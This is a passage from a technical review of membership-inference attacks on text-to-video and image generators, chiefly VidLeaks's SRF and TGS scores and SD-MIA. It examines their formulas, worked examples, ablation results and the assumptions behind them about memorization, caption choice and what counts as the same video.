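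The fine-tuning ran for 500 passes over the 100 photographs, which is close to ideal for memorization. The attack weakened as Pang and Wang enlarged the training set to 1,000 images, and it strengthened with the number of passes. InstructVideo's fine-tuning made about 180 passes over its 900 animal clips, which is within the range they tested. AnimateDiff's training on ten million clips is far outside that range, so a strong result on InstructVideo is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a generator that has only been through ordinary large-scale training.

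In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried Pang and Wang's attack on versions of Stable Diffusion that had not been fine-tuned. Its AUC was about 60% on versions 1.2 to 1.5 and 47% on version 3.5. They propose a different attack, SD-MIA, which changes the caption and checks whether the generator still produces something close to the original image.

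The idea is that a generator may learn to map a training caption, along with captions very similar to it, onto one particular image. Small changes of wording would then make little difference. For an image the generator never trained on, a changed caption should lead to a different picture. The attack works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the caption in three ways. It changes the wording, the artistic style, or the content itself, so that a cat on a chair may become a dog on a sofa. The tester keeps only rewrites that remain close enough to the original caption.
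2. The tester generates ten images from each rewritten caption.
3. A captioning model describes the target and every generated image. The tester combines each image's vector with that of its description, and scores the generated images by how closely they match the target.
4. The tester averages only the highest scores, since a generator that has memorized an image may reproduce it in some attempts and not in others.
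5. The tester subtracts the score obtained with the original caption. A small drop suggests membership.

A weakness of the last step is that the drop will also be small if the generator never came close to the target with any caption, as one would expect for many non-members.

On a benchmark with closely matched members and non-members, SD-MIA had an AUC of about 66% on versions 1.2 to 1.5 and 67% on version 3.5. At 5% FPR, it identified 14% to 18% of members. It beat every other attack that Qi and colleagues tried, including several that use the model's internal predictions, but it would give the owner of a single image only weak evidence that the model was trained on it. Qi and colleagues also tested three closed commercial models, but those results are harder to interpret because the presumed members came from LAION-2B, a public image collection, and the developers have not disclosed whether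 they trained on it.

The attack does much better on groups of images, with an AUC above 95% when Qi and colleagues scored sets of 30. A rough calculation shows why. If member and non-member scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 66% means that the curves' centres are about 0.58 standard deviations apart. Averaging 30 independent scores divides the random variation by $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, which widens the gap to 3.2 standard deviations and raises the AUC to about 99%. Averaging amplifies any other systematic difference between the groups just as much, so matching members and non-members matters even more for sets.

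A photographer with 30 disputed pictures can average their scores to cancel noise. Averaging over the hundreds of frames in a single video cancels very little, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and share one caption, so their scores rise and fall together. To get the same gain, a filmmaker would need 30 separate clips.

Generating video also takes more compute than generating images. Testing one target with the original caption and three rewrites, one of each kind, takes 40 generations at ten attempts per prompt. Wang and colleagues used at most five clips per prompt in VidLeaks.

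### Two claims about memorization in video

Wang and colleagues argue that image attacks fail on video for reasons beyond noise and cost. They claim that a text-to-video generator memorizes only a few distinctive keyframes, so averaging over all the frames weakens the signal. They also claim that it learns the general character of a movement but not its exact path, so comparing motion pixel by pixel is useless. VidLeaks therefore measures resemblance to keyframes and consistency between repeated generations.

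The evidence for the keyframe claim is indirect. With AnimateDiff and no labelled videos, comparing every generated frame with every frame of the target and averaging the results gives an AUC of 73.4%. Counting only the best-matching keyframes gives 81.61%. Using a single vector for each whole video gives 47.5%, which is worse than guessing.

Sparse memorization isn't the only explanation for the improvement from using the best matches instead of averaging. A target video may contain several scenes while the generated clip shows only one. Averaging penalizes such targets whether or not they are members, and taking the best matches removes that penalty. The training loss also gives no reason to expect a preference for keyframes, because it covers every frame the training program selects, regardless of which ones a tool like FFmpeg would later pick out. In a clip with little movement, this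 test can't distinguish a generator that memorized every frame from one that memorized a single frame.

For the motion claim, Wang and colleagues tested a score based on optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each pixel's content moves between two frames. The score's AUC was only 60.33%. However, it measures how much motion varies among clips generated from the same prompt. It does not compare their motion with the target video's, so it cannot show whether the target's motion reappears.

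### What direct measurements of memorization found

*Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures the copying of content and the copying of motion separately. A different team made Panda-70M.

For content, they compare every frame of the generated clip with every frame of the training video, using SSCD, a model designed to detect copied images. The highest similarity is the score, and a score above 0.4 counts as memorization, so one copied frame is enough. An earlier study by Rahman and colleagues compared whole frame sequences. When people judged 1,000 generated clips, the single-frame score matched their judgments better than the whole-sequence score, with an AUC of 99.5% against 97.4%. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to look for the best matches instead of averaging, though it doesn't show that the generators memorized only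 a few frames.

For motion, Chen and colleagues compute the optical flow between neighbouring frames in both videos and take the cosine similarity of the two flows at each pixel. Two pixels moving the same way score 1, a pixel moving right scores 0 against one moving up, and opposite directions score −1. Averaging over the pixels gives $\bar S_{i,j}$, the similarity between the $i$-th movement in the generated clip and the $j$-th in the training video. The final score is the best match over three movements in a row:

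$$\text{OFS-3} = \max_{i,j}\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{n=0}^{2} \bar S_{i+n,\,j+n}$$

A score above 0.5 counts as memorized motion. They first discard still frames and camera pans, in which nearly every pixel moves the same way, because unrelated videos can easily share those. This filter raised the score's agreement with human judges from an AUC of 75.8% to 97.4%. The score that Wang and colleagues rejected had no such filter, so its failure may partly reflect how they used optical flow.

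To provoke copying, Chen and colleagues took 500 captions from the videos with the most near-duplicates in WebVid-10M. For images, they used prompts already known to make image generators copy.

| Model | Training data tested | Content copied | Motion copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| ModelScope | LAION images | 15.40% | not applicable |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.21% | 25.25% |
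| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.93% | 22.68% |
| RaMViD, which takes no prompt | UCF-101 | 45.00% | 23.75% |

All four text-to-video models copied motion more often than content, and the two VideoCrafter models copied motion five to six times as often. This conflicts less than it seems to with the claim that generators don't reproduce particular movements, because the threshold for copied motion is lenient. A generated clip scores 0.5 if half its pixels move exactly as in the training video and the other half move in unrelated directions, and the match has to last for only four frames. Chen and colleagues also show much closer matches, such as a waving flag that scored 0.88. These results suggest that generators can reproduce a brief stretch of movement quite closely when the training data repeat it often, and that ordinary training clips probably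 leave a looser trace.

These rates come from 500 captions, chosen from a dataset of 10.7 million because they were likely to cause trouble, so we can learn almost nothing from them about a typical clip. Chen and colleagues also give no matching rates for videos that the models never trained on. Without those, nobody can tell how much of the 19–33% would have occurred by chance, particularly for common movements that the filter lets through.

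The ModelScope figures matter for VidLeaks because InstructVideo is a fine-tuned ModelScope. The original model already copied some WebVid clips, so the preference tuning cannot explain all the memorization in InstructVideo. ModelScope copied content in only 18% of attempts with the most duplicated captions, while Wang and colleagues identified 62.28% of InstructVideo's members at a 1% false positive rate without labelled videos. These results are compatible, because a membership test can detect traces too weak to count as copying. But the gap is large, and either the repeated tuning or a difference between the two datasets would have to explain much of it.

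A keyframe match may also come from image training data, as the LAION row suggests. ModelScope, like AnimateDiff, builds on Stable Diffusion, and it reproduced images from Stable Diffusion's training data as well as frames from video. If a filmmaker's video was never in a video dataset but a still from it appeared on a web page that LAION collected, the generator might reproduce that still, and a keyframe test would wrongly indicate that the generator had trained on the video.

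Copying is also easiest for the developer to detect. Chen and colleagues detect it during generation by comparing the network's noise predictions with and without the prompt, since a prompt tied to a memorized clip changes the prediction unusually strongly. After one denoising step, which took about 0.7 seconds, this method identified copied content with an AUC of 89.2% and copied motion with an AUC of 81.4%. A service could use it as a memorization filter like Google's.

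### What counts as the same video

A video can be partly in a training set, because dataset builders cut long recordings into short clips and training programs use only some frames of each clip. With images, an attacker rarely has to decide what counts as the item, since most are either in the set or not, although a cropped or resized copy can cause some doubt.

Researchers use different definitions. VidLeaks treats as members the clips that appear in the training dataset. Song and colleagues also count an equivalent training example made from the same video content. Chen and colleagues, who are measuring copying and not membership, need only one matching frame. Three possible rules give different answers to four common cases:

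| What the training set contains | Same file | Same footage | Same source video |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shorter or re-edited cut of the target | no | yes, for the shared part | yes |
| A different video that shares one frame with the target | no | no | no |
| Another clip from the same long video | no | no | yes |
| A re-upload of the target | no | yes | yes |

The most sensible default for a text-to-video generator is the same-footage rule, which counts a target video as a member if the training set contains a continuous stretch of it. The content of the frames affects what the network learns, while a new file name or a different compression setting has almost no effect.

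When a clip has been re-cut, a membership test's result applies only to the part that is in the dataset. If a filmmaker tests a 20-second scene and the dataset contains eight seconds of it, a good test should find a match in those eight seconds and nowhere else. Comparing the generated clip with the whole scene would dilute the evidence. The model may also have learned some parts of those eight seconds better than others, because training can use only a few frames at a time. At 25 frames per second, an average WebVid clip has about 450 frames, and a program that trains on 16 at a time uses fewer than 4% of them on each pass.

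A video should not count as a member of the training set just because it shares one frame with a training video. Unrelated videos can contain the same title card, logo or stock photograph, which may strongly affect a membership score based on keyframes. A shared frame can still matter by itself, for instance if it shows a private photograph, but the tester should claim only that the model trained on that image.

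The hardest case is a clip whose source video supplied a different clip to the training set. The two clips may share a location, people, lighting and even a caption style without sharing a moment, and the same-footage rule counts the first as a non-member. If a documentary maker tests one scene and gets a positive result because the developer trained on another, the result is wrong for that scene, but the developer did use their film. The same result would mislead someone who had asked for the tested scene to be deleted.

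This case also affects how researchers should run the membership game. Panda-70M has, on average, nearly 19 clips from each of its long videos. If a referee assigned clips to the training set by coin flip, a clip with 18 others from its source would have a 1 in 262,144 chance of landing on the same side as all of them. Most non-members would then come from the same videos as some members, and might score like members themselves. Researchers can avoid this by assigning all the clips from a source video to the same side.

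A re-upload counts as a member under the same-footage rule, since the training program would see nearly the same frames. A positive result for a YouTuber's video therefore cannot show whether the developer collected it from YouTube or found a copy on another site, which could matter in a dispute over a platform's terms. Re-uploads can also contaminate a set of supposed non-members. Wang and colleagues suggest collecting videos created after the model's training data ends, which is sound if the tester can establish when someone recorded the footage. The upload date alone is not enough, because an old clip gets a new date each time someone posts it again.

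## The two measurements made on generated clips

To test a video, Wang and colleagues have a captioning model describe it, send the description to the generator as a prompt, and save the resulting clips. They then compute two scores. SRF measures how closely the generated frames resemble the target video's keyframes. TGS, short for Temporal Generative Stability, measures how much the steadiness of the clips varies across several runs of the same prompt. VidLeaks expands SRF as "Spatial Reconstruction Fidelity" in the abstract and "Sparse Reconstruction Fidelity" in the body, but gives only one formula for it.

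### SRF: resemblance to the keyframes

Suppose the target video has $M$ keyframes and the generated clip has $N$ frames. CLIP turns the keyframes into vectors $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and the generated frames into vectors $\tilde f_1, \dots, \tilde f_N$. For each generated frame $\tilde f_i$, the tester computes the cosine similarity to every keyframe and averages the $K$ highest values:

$$\text{SRF}_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} {\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,M\}}}^{(j)} \cos(\tilde f_i, f_k)$$

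The symbol $\max^{(j)}$ stands for the $j$-th largest value. The clip's score is the average over all its frames, and a higher score points towards membership:

$$S_{\text{SRF}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SRF}_i$$

Take an invented target video with four keyframes, two from a kitchen and two from a garden, and a generated clip of three frames that shows only a kitchen. With $K = 2$, the calculation looks like this:

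| Generated frame | Keyframe 1 (kitchen) | Keyframe 2 (kitchen) | Keyframe 3 (garden) | Keyframe 4 (garden) | Average of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

The clip's SRF is (0.85 + 0.86 + 0.78)/3, or 0.83. Averaging over all four keyframes would give only 0.66, because the garden keyframes would lower the score even though the generated clip doesn't show a garden.

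SRF does not measure how a clip changes over time. The same clip played backwards would also score 0.83, and a clip frozen on its first frame would score 0.85, slightly more than the original.

The "sparse" in SRF refers only to the target's keyframes. The score averages over every generated frame, so a brief copy can have little effect on it. If one frame of a 16-frame clip reproduces a keyframe almost exactly and scores 0.98, while the other 15 score 0.75, the clip's SRF is 0.764. A clip that only loosely resembles the target, scoring 0.77 on every frame, gets a higher SRF. In their memorization study, Chen, Liu and colleagues instead scored each clip by its single best match, which would have detected the copy.

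The result also depends on which frames count as keyframes. FFmpeg can pick the frames that a video file stores whole, or the frames where the picture changes sharply, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which rule they used.

### TGS: steadiness across repeated runs

TGS builds on a measure from VBench, a benchmark for video generators. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, use it to check whether the background of a scene stays the same throughout a clip. With the frames now numbered from 0 to $N-1$, the consistency value for frame $i$ is the average of its similarity to the previous frame and its similarity to the opening frame:

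$$C_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\cos(\tilde f_i, \tilde f_{i-1}) + \cos(\tilde f_i, \tilde f_0)\right)$$

The benchmark averages these values into one number per clip, as the formula in *VideoMark* (2025) shows. Wang and colleagues keep them separate, as a list $\mathcal{V} = [C_1, \dots, C_{N-1}]$. They run the same prompt $Q$ times, which gives $Q$ lists, and take the standard deviation at each position $j$ in the list. The average of these standard deviations is the TGS score:

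$$s[j] = \text{StdDev}\left(\mathcal{V}_1[j], \dots, \mathcal{V}_Q[j]\right), \qquad S_{\text{TGS}} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} s[j]$$

A low score means that the clips are about equally steady in every run. This suggests that the video was in the training data, because a generator that has learned a particular scene should produce it in much the same way whatever noise it starts from.

Here are three invented runs of one prompt, each with three frames:

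| Run | Frame 1 to frame 0 | Frame 2 to frame 1 | Frame 2 to frame 0 | $C_1$ | $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.02 | 0.06 |

For frame 1 the previous frame is also the opening frame, so both halves of the formula are equal. The TGS score is (0.02 + 0.06)/2, or 0.04, using the common version of the standard deviation that divides by $Q-1$. Dividing by $Q$ would give 0.033 but shrink every video's score by the same factor, leaving the ranking unchanged.

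Wang and colleagues describe TGS as measuring "semantic consistency across multiple queries", but the formula never compares frames from different runs. If three runs showed a kitchen, a beach and a parking garage, and all were equally steady, TGS would be 0, the most member-like score possible. To check whether the runs show the same scene, a tester would have to compare their frames directly.

TGS also captures little about motion. *ConsistI2V* (2024) uses the same kind of measure for backgrounds because CLIP features describe the overall scene and change little when the subject changes. If a woman crossed a room from left to right in one run and from right to left in the next, the two clips would have nearly the same consistency values.

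### Each score alone

VidLeaks tests the scores in three settings, which differ in what the tester already holds. In the supervised setting the tester has labelled members and non-members, in the reference-based setting only known non-members, and in the query-only setting no labelled videos at all. The AUCs of the two scores by themselves, without labelled members, are as follows:

| Generator | SRF, reference-based | SRF, query-only | TGS, reference-based | TGS, query-only |
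|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 82.70% | 81.61% | 82.63% | 71.07% |
| Mira | 83.15% | 77.18% | 73.75% | 64.27% |
| InstructVideo | 96.62% | 96.54% | 91.31% | 79.32% |

SRF is the stronger score, especially when few false positives are allowed. In the query-only setting, at a 1% false positive rate, SRF identifies 11.40% of members on AnimateDiff, 2.86% on Mira and 48.88% on InstructVideo. TGS identifies 2.00%, 1.00% and 9.68% respectively, so on Mira it does no better than guessing.

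TGS's AUC is 9 to 12 points higher in the reference-based setting on all three generators. Wang and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the lack of normalization hurts TGS more, but normalization cannot improve the AUC of a single score. The tester subtracts the known non-members' average score from each TGS score and divides by the non-members' standard deviation. This doesn't change how the videos rank, and AUC depends only on the ranking.

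Something else must differ, most likely the test videos, since the reference-based setting tests on a fifth of the non-members and the query-only setting tests on all of them. With about 100 members and 100 non-members, sampling error typically moves an AUC near 80% by about three points, which is too little to explain a gap this large in the same direction on three generators. Until the gap is explained, TGS's own AUC on AnimateDiff could be anywhere between 71% and 83%.

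### Variations on SRF

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. VidLeaks doesn't name the generator for most of them, but the baseline figures are those for AnimateDiff.

They tried SRF with $K$ set to 1, 3 and 5, and the AUC hardly changed. It dropped clearly when they averaged over all the keyframes or all the target's frames. They plot these results without listing the values, but they give numbers in all three settings for two alternatives to SRF. One averages over every pair of frames, and the other compares single vectors for whole videos.

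| Method | Supervised | Reference-based | Query-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-video comparison | 57.2% | 53.0% | 47.5% |
| Frame-by-frame average | 89.3% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| SRF alone | 92.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| SRF and TGS together | 93.5% | 88.7% | 82.9% |

VidLeaks compares the rival methods with SRF and TGS combined, which makes the gaps look larger than a like-for-like comparison would. The frame-by-frame average trails SRF alone by about eight points when the tester has no labelled members, but by only three points in the supervised setting. The small supervised gap casts doubt on the claim that averaging destroys the signal, because a classifier could not recover destroyed evidence, however many labelled videos the tester had. It seems more likely that averaging mixes the evidence with something else, such as the number of scenes in the target, and that the classifier partly learns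 to correct for this.

The flat result for $K$ also gives only weak support to the claim that generators memorize a few isolated keyframes. If a generator had memorized one keyframe of a video, $K = 5$ would average it with four that the generator had not memorized, and the score should get worse. Target videos with five keyframes or fewer can't explain the flat result, because for them $K = 5$ already averages over all the keyframes, which did clearly worse across the test set. A simpler explanation is that the best-matching keyframes usually come from the same shot and look alike, so counting one or five makes little difference. SRF would then gain from finding the right scene in the target, which helps with members and non-members alike.

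### Variations on TGS

TGS improves with more runs. In the supervised setting, its AUC rises from 66.3% with two runs to 76.8% with five, and the AUC of the two scores combined rises from 89.7% to 93.5%. Wang and colleagues report that the gains level off from about four runs. Any score built on a standard deviation would improve with more runs, because a standard deviation estimated from only a few is imprecise. If the values follow a bell curve, the estimate from two runs has a typical error of about 60% of the true value, against 34% for five runs and 23% for ten.

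With two runs, TGS and SRF together have an AUC of 89.7%, below the 92.19% that SRF reaches alone in the same setting. A tester who can make only a few runs might do better to leave TGS out, provided that SRF's AUC doesn't depend on extra runs.

TGS also separates members from non-members better later in a clip. When Wang and colleagues divided the list of positions into three equal segments, the separation tended to grow from one segment to the next. The formula makes this likely because early frames have had little time to drift from the opening frame, so their consistency values are all close to 1 and cannot differ much between runs.

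To test whether keeping the positions separate helps, they compared TGS with a simpler version that averages each run's list first and then takes the standard deviation of those averages. The two can differ sharply. If three runs have the lists (0.96, 0.80), (0.88, 0.88) and (0.80, 0.96), each averages 0.88, so the simpler version is 0 while TGS is 0.08. In the reference-based setting, TGS had an AUC of 82.63% and the simpler version 80.86%. On a test set this small, a difference of 1.8 points is only mild evidence for keeping the positions separate.

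Wang and colleagues built two rivals to TGS by replacing the background-consistency values and keeping the rest of the recipe. For subject consistency, they used features from DINO, which follow the main subject more closely than CLIP's do. For movement, they used optical flow. The table gives the AUC, with the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate in brackets:

| Score | Supervised | Reference-based | Query-only |
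|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 65.22% (0.84%) | 74.19% (4.20%) | 63.17% (1.20%) |
| Optical flow | 68.59% (1.84%) | 67.42% (5.04%) | 60.33% (1.00%) |
| TGS | 76.75% (2.52%) | 82.63% (5.88%) | 71.07% (2.00%) |

TGS has the highest AUC in every setting, by 8 to 15 points, but the methods barely differ at the strict threshold. The reference-based percentages there fit a test set of 119 members, which would mean that TGS identified seven, optical flow six and subject consistency five. Subject consistency and TGS do worse in the supervised setting than in the reference-based one, although a tester with more labelled videos should do at least as well. Either the classifier learned poorly from its roughly 800 training videos or the test sets are too small for fine comparisons.

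Wang and colleagues conclude that the temporal signal comes from the stability of the whole scene, and that subjects and pixel movements are too noisy. The results fit this conclusion, but they cover only three ways of measuring steadiness within a clip, none of which takes the target video's own motion into account.

### Randomized settings, compression and lower resolution

Wang and colleagues randomized the generator's settings as a defence, varying the guidance strength by up to 0.5 and the number of denoising rounds by one. For comparison, people usually run Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a guidance strength of about 7.5.

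In the reference-based setting, the AUC rose from 88.68% to 89.97% with random guidance and 89.82% with random rounds. The share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate fell from 27.73% to 19.33% and 21.01%, respectively. If the test set again had 119 members, the tester caught 33 of them without the defence, 23 with random guidance and 25 with random rounds. In the supervised setting, the count rose from 59 to 63 and 68, respectively. These swings are too large to tell whether the defence hurts a tester who needs few false alarms.

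Such light randomization is unlikely to have had a large effect on TGS. Suppose the runs vary by 0.02 for a member and 0.03 for a non-member, and random settings add independent variation of 0.01. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the scores become 0.022 and 0.032, and the gap barely shrinks. If the settings added variation of 0.05, the scores would be 0.054 and 0.058, and the gap would be less than half its original size. A service that randomized more aggressively would probably weaken TGS, but its customers would get less predictable output. SRF would be less affected, because it compares the clip with the target and does not depend on how much the runs differ.

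The tests of video quality used H.264, a common compression standard, and lower resolution, for instance from 1280 by 720 pixels down to 480 by 270. They give only AUCs:

| Video quality | Supervised | Reference-based | Query-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.46% | 88.68% | 82.92% |
| H.264 compression | 91.70% | 85.47% | 81.50% |
| Lower resolution | 92.52% | 88.63% | 82.75% |

These small drops matter to owners, who may have only a compressed copy of their video. Wang and colleagues also take them as a sign that the attack detects memorization "rather than low-level visual artifacts". The result supports this only in part. It rules out a dependence on fine detail, but the common CLIP models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels a side before processing it, so lowering the resolution to 270 lines removes little that they would have used. The attack could still depend on coarser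 differences between members and non-members, such as what the videos show.

### A quiet room, a fast chase and a city at night

TGS compares generated clips only with one another. The target video affects the score only through its caption, so two videos with the same caption have the same TGS, apart from random variation between runs. One caption shown in VidLeaks describes a skier on a snowy slope, with trees and other skiers in the background and an overcast sky. Thousands of videos fit that description, and TGS would classify them all the same way even if the generator had trained on just one of them.

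A non-member video might show a man at a desk talking about tax forms, filmed with a fixed camera in a plain room. Its caption describes a scene where hardly anything changes, and a competent generator will produce such a scene every time. In three runs, the consistency values might be 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 at the first position and 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 at the second. Both standard deviations are 0.01, so the TGS score is 0.01 and the video looks like a member.

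The TGS score can be misleading for a member whose caption leaves a lot open. If the caption describes a motorcycle chase through a crowded market, one run may follow the rider, another may sweep across the stalls, and a third may lose the rider behind a truck. The values might be 0.95, 0.87 and 0.79 at the first position and 0.90, 0.78 and 0.66 at the second. The standard deviations are then 0.08 and 0.12, and the TGS score is 0.10, which makes the video look like a non-member. The score would identify this video as a member only if the generator reproduced it closely in every run, and a tester could then recognize it by looking at the clips.

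Researchers who evaluate video generators know the problem with still scenes. Huang and colleagues noted that a completely static video can do well on background consistency, and they added a separate measure of movement. *WorldArena* (2026) adjusts its background score for the amount of movement in a clip. *WBench* (2026) has a correction for a related test, which checks whether a camera that leaves a place and comes back finds the same view. It multiplies the similarity between the opening frame and the return frame by

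$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{1 - s_{\min}}{0.15}\right)$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest similarity between the opening frame and ten frames in between. If the view never changes much and $s_{\min}$ is 0.97, the factor is 0.2, and a near-perfect 0.98 becomes about 0.20. TGS has no correction of this kind. One remedy would be to measure how much the generated clips move and compare the target only with known non-members whose clips move about as much.

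TGS may be less effective on newer generators. *WorldJen* (2026) reports that the background-consistency scores of modern generators cluster around 0.97 to 0.99. Those scores are for whole generators, and single frames surely vary more. But if the values for individual frames also stayed in that range, no TGS score could exceed about 0.011, and the difference between a member and a non-member would be smaller still.

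SRF does use the target video, but it has a different weakness. It can rank a non-member that shows a common scene well above a member that shows an unusual one. A non-member might show a city skyline at night from the air. Stock libraries hold countless shots like it, so any decent generator can generate one from the caption, and the clip might score 0.91. A member might show a glassblower shaping a blue horse at a cluttered bench. The generator may have learned something from that clip and still get the horse, the bench and the light partly wrong, so the clip might score 0.80.

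The tester could correct for this by measuring how well the generated clips match other videos that fit the same caption. If the skyline clips score 0.90 against 20 other night skylines, the target's advantage is 0.01. If the glassblower clips score 0.70 against other videos of glassblowers, the target's advantage is 0.10, and the glassblower video, which is the member, now ranks higher. The correction requires similar videos that the generator did not train on, which are harder to find for glassblowers than for skylines. Wang and colleagues don't test anything like it. Their reference-based setting compares every target with the same average over assorted non-members, whatever the target shows.

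### Whether the ablations point to memorization

Each ablation keeps the same members and non-members and changes only the measurement, so the ablations show which measurement best separates the WebVid clips from the Panda-70M clips, given AnimateDiff's output. Wang and colleagues take their results as evidence for a broader claim, that text-to-video generators memorize keyframes and the way scenes unfold.

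If the WebVid clips tended to show calmer and more familiar scenes, their captions would produce steadier clips and closer matches with any generator. More runs would still improve TGS, because they reduce noise. Later frames would still separate the groups better, because clips need time to drift. For any target with several scenes, the best-matching keyframes would still beat an average over all of them. Memorization would also produce these results, so the ablations can't distinguish between the two explanations. Wang and colleagues check for differences between the datasets in a separate experiment.

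SRF's scores on Mira and AnimateDiff give a small reason to doubt that it mainly detects memorized appearance. Mira's frame layers were trained on video and AnimateDiff's were not, so if SRF mainly detected appearance, it should do better on Mira. But in the query-only setting it does better on AnimateDiff, at 81.61% against 77.18%. Mira's membership labels are uncertain, which could explain some of the gap, and AnimateDiff's motion module can carry a little appearance.

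A simple experiment would help show whether AnimateDiff's SRF result reflects memorization of WebVid. SRF needs only frames, so a tester could remove the motion module, give the same captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and compute SRF on its still images. If the AUC stayed near 80%, SRF could not be measuring what AnimateDiff learned from WebVid. If it fell towards 50%, the resemblance would have to come from the motion module, and the case for memorization would be much stronger.

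## Replacing the missing training caption

Both VidLeaks scores depend on a prompt. The obvious choice is the training caption, the text that the developer paired with the video during training, but a tester rarely has it. A filmmaker who suspects that a generator was trained on their work has the video, but someone else assembled the dataset and chose the captions. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that no tester has the training captions, even one who has videos labelled as members or non-members of the training set.

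Stock-footage contributors are a partial exception. WebVid's captions came from the web along with the clips, so a contributor may have written the training caption for their own video.

### Why the caption is hard to guess

Dataset builders often have a model write new captions instead of keeping the text that came with a video, as in MiraData and Panda-70M. To reproduce such a caption, an outsider would need to know which model wrote it and what instructions and frames the model was given. Many captioning models also generate text partly at random, so the same model can produce a different caption for the same video on a second run.

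Suppose a tester's captioning model has an 80% chance of matching each word of the training caption. For a 12-word caption, the WebVid average, the chance of matching every word is $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%. For a 318-word caption, the MiraData average, even a 99% chance per word gives only $0.99^{318}$, or about 4%. Words in real sentences aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but the chance of an exact match still falls quickly as captions get longer.

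### One video, from caption to clip

Suppose a filmmaker wants to test a shot of a woman mending a bicycle in a courtyard. The developer trained on it with the caption "Woman repairing bike outdoors, bicycle, repair", which the filmmaker has never seen. The test then runs as follows:

1. The filmmaker gives the video to a public captioning model, which returns a surrogate caption: "A woman in a yellow raincoat kneels beside an upturned red bicycle in a cobbled courtyard and tightens the rear wheel as light rain begins."
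2. The filmmaker sends this text to the generator as a prompt, several times.
3. The generator returns a different clip each time, most of them showing a yellow raincoat, a red bicycle and cobbles.
4. The filmmaker computes SRF and TGS from the clips.

The prompt mentions the raincoat and the cobbles, so they would probably appear and raise SRF whether or not the generator had trained on the shot. The surrogate caption can also cause the attack to miss a member. If the generator learned to connect this shot with the short training caption, a long description in other words may not make it reproduce the shot.

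### Surrogate captions did better than training captions

Wang and colleagues normally used Google's Gemini Pro to write the surrogate captions. In a separate experiment, they compared it with the captions that came with the datasets, with ByteDance's Doubao, and with Gemini captions from which they had randomly dropped 30% of the words. The Gemini figures are again those for AnimateDiff. The table gives the AUC, with the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate in brackets:

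| Caption | Supervised | Reference-based | Query-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own caption | 89.06% (32.77%) | 86.99% (10.84%) | 80.67% (8.60%) |
| Gemini Pro, 30% of words dropped | 90.34% (34.35%) | 88.55% (32.77%) | 82.53% (12.80%) |
| Gemini Pro | 93.46% (49.58%) | 88.68% (27.73%) | 82.92% (12.60%) |
| Doubao | 98.06% (62.57%) | 90.84% (34.45%) | 85.25% (31.00%) |

The datasets' own captions have the lowest AUC in every setting. For a tester without labelled members, Gemini's captions beat them by only about two points, which could be chance. Even with 500 members and 500 non-members, sampling error moves an AUC near 83% by about 1.3 points. Doubao's lead is much harder to attribute to chance, at nine points in the supervised setting and nearly five in the query-only setting.

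The choice of captioning model matters most at the strict threshold. In the query-only setting, the attack identified 155 of 500 members with Doubao's captions, 63 with Gemini's and 43 with the datasets' own. A real tester in that setting cannot find out which captioning model works better, and the result for a single video may depend on which one they picked.

When the attacker had no labelled members, dropping words from Gemini's captions made little difference. The AUC fell by 0.1 points in the reference-based setting and 0.4 in the query-only setting, while the share of members identified at the strict threshold rose slightly in both. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the attack tolerates poor captions, though they didn't try dropping words from the training captions.

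Three of the four reference-based shares at the strict threshold in the table correspond to whole numbers of members out of 119, but the fourth, 10.84%, does not. The rows may therefore come from slightly different sets of test videos, which would make small differences between them even less meaningful.

### Why a more detailed caption might help

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that modern captioning models write more detailed descriptions, which push the generator to reconstruct specific details and so widen the gap between members and non-members. The second is that WebVid's captions, although the generator trained on them, are often too short or vague to bring out what it memorized.

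The word-dropping result is weak evidence against the first explanation, because removing almost a third of the words should have removed much of the detail. VidLeaks doesn't report how long or detailed the captions were, so readers can't check whether Doubao's were the most detailed. Extra detail can help only so much on AnimateDiff, because its text encoder, taken from Stable Diffusion 1.5, accepts at most 77 tokens, and a long caption may lose its ending.

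The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the copying that Chen, Liu and colleagues measured in ModelScope, since they prompted it with WebVid's own captions. But those captions belonged to heavily duplicated videos, so WebVid captions may not usually trigger memorization. Mira would provide a better test because its training captions are already long and detailed. If short captions are the problem, surrogate captions should have no advantage there.

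The comparison between caption sources may also be uneven. In the first row of the table, members presumably get WebVid captions, while non-members get Panda-70M captions, which captioning models wrote to describe the clips. If the Panda-70M captions are more accurate, they would bring the non-members' clips closer to their targets and shrink the gap between the two groups. Gemini and Doubao describe both groups in the same way, so their advantage could come from avoiding this mismatch.

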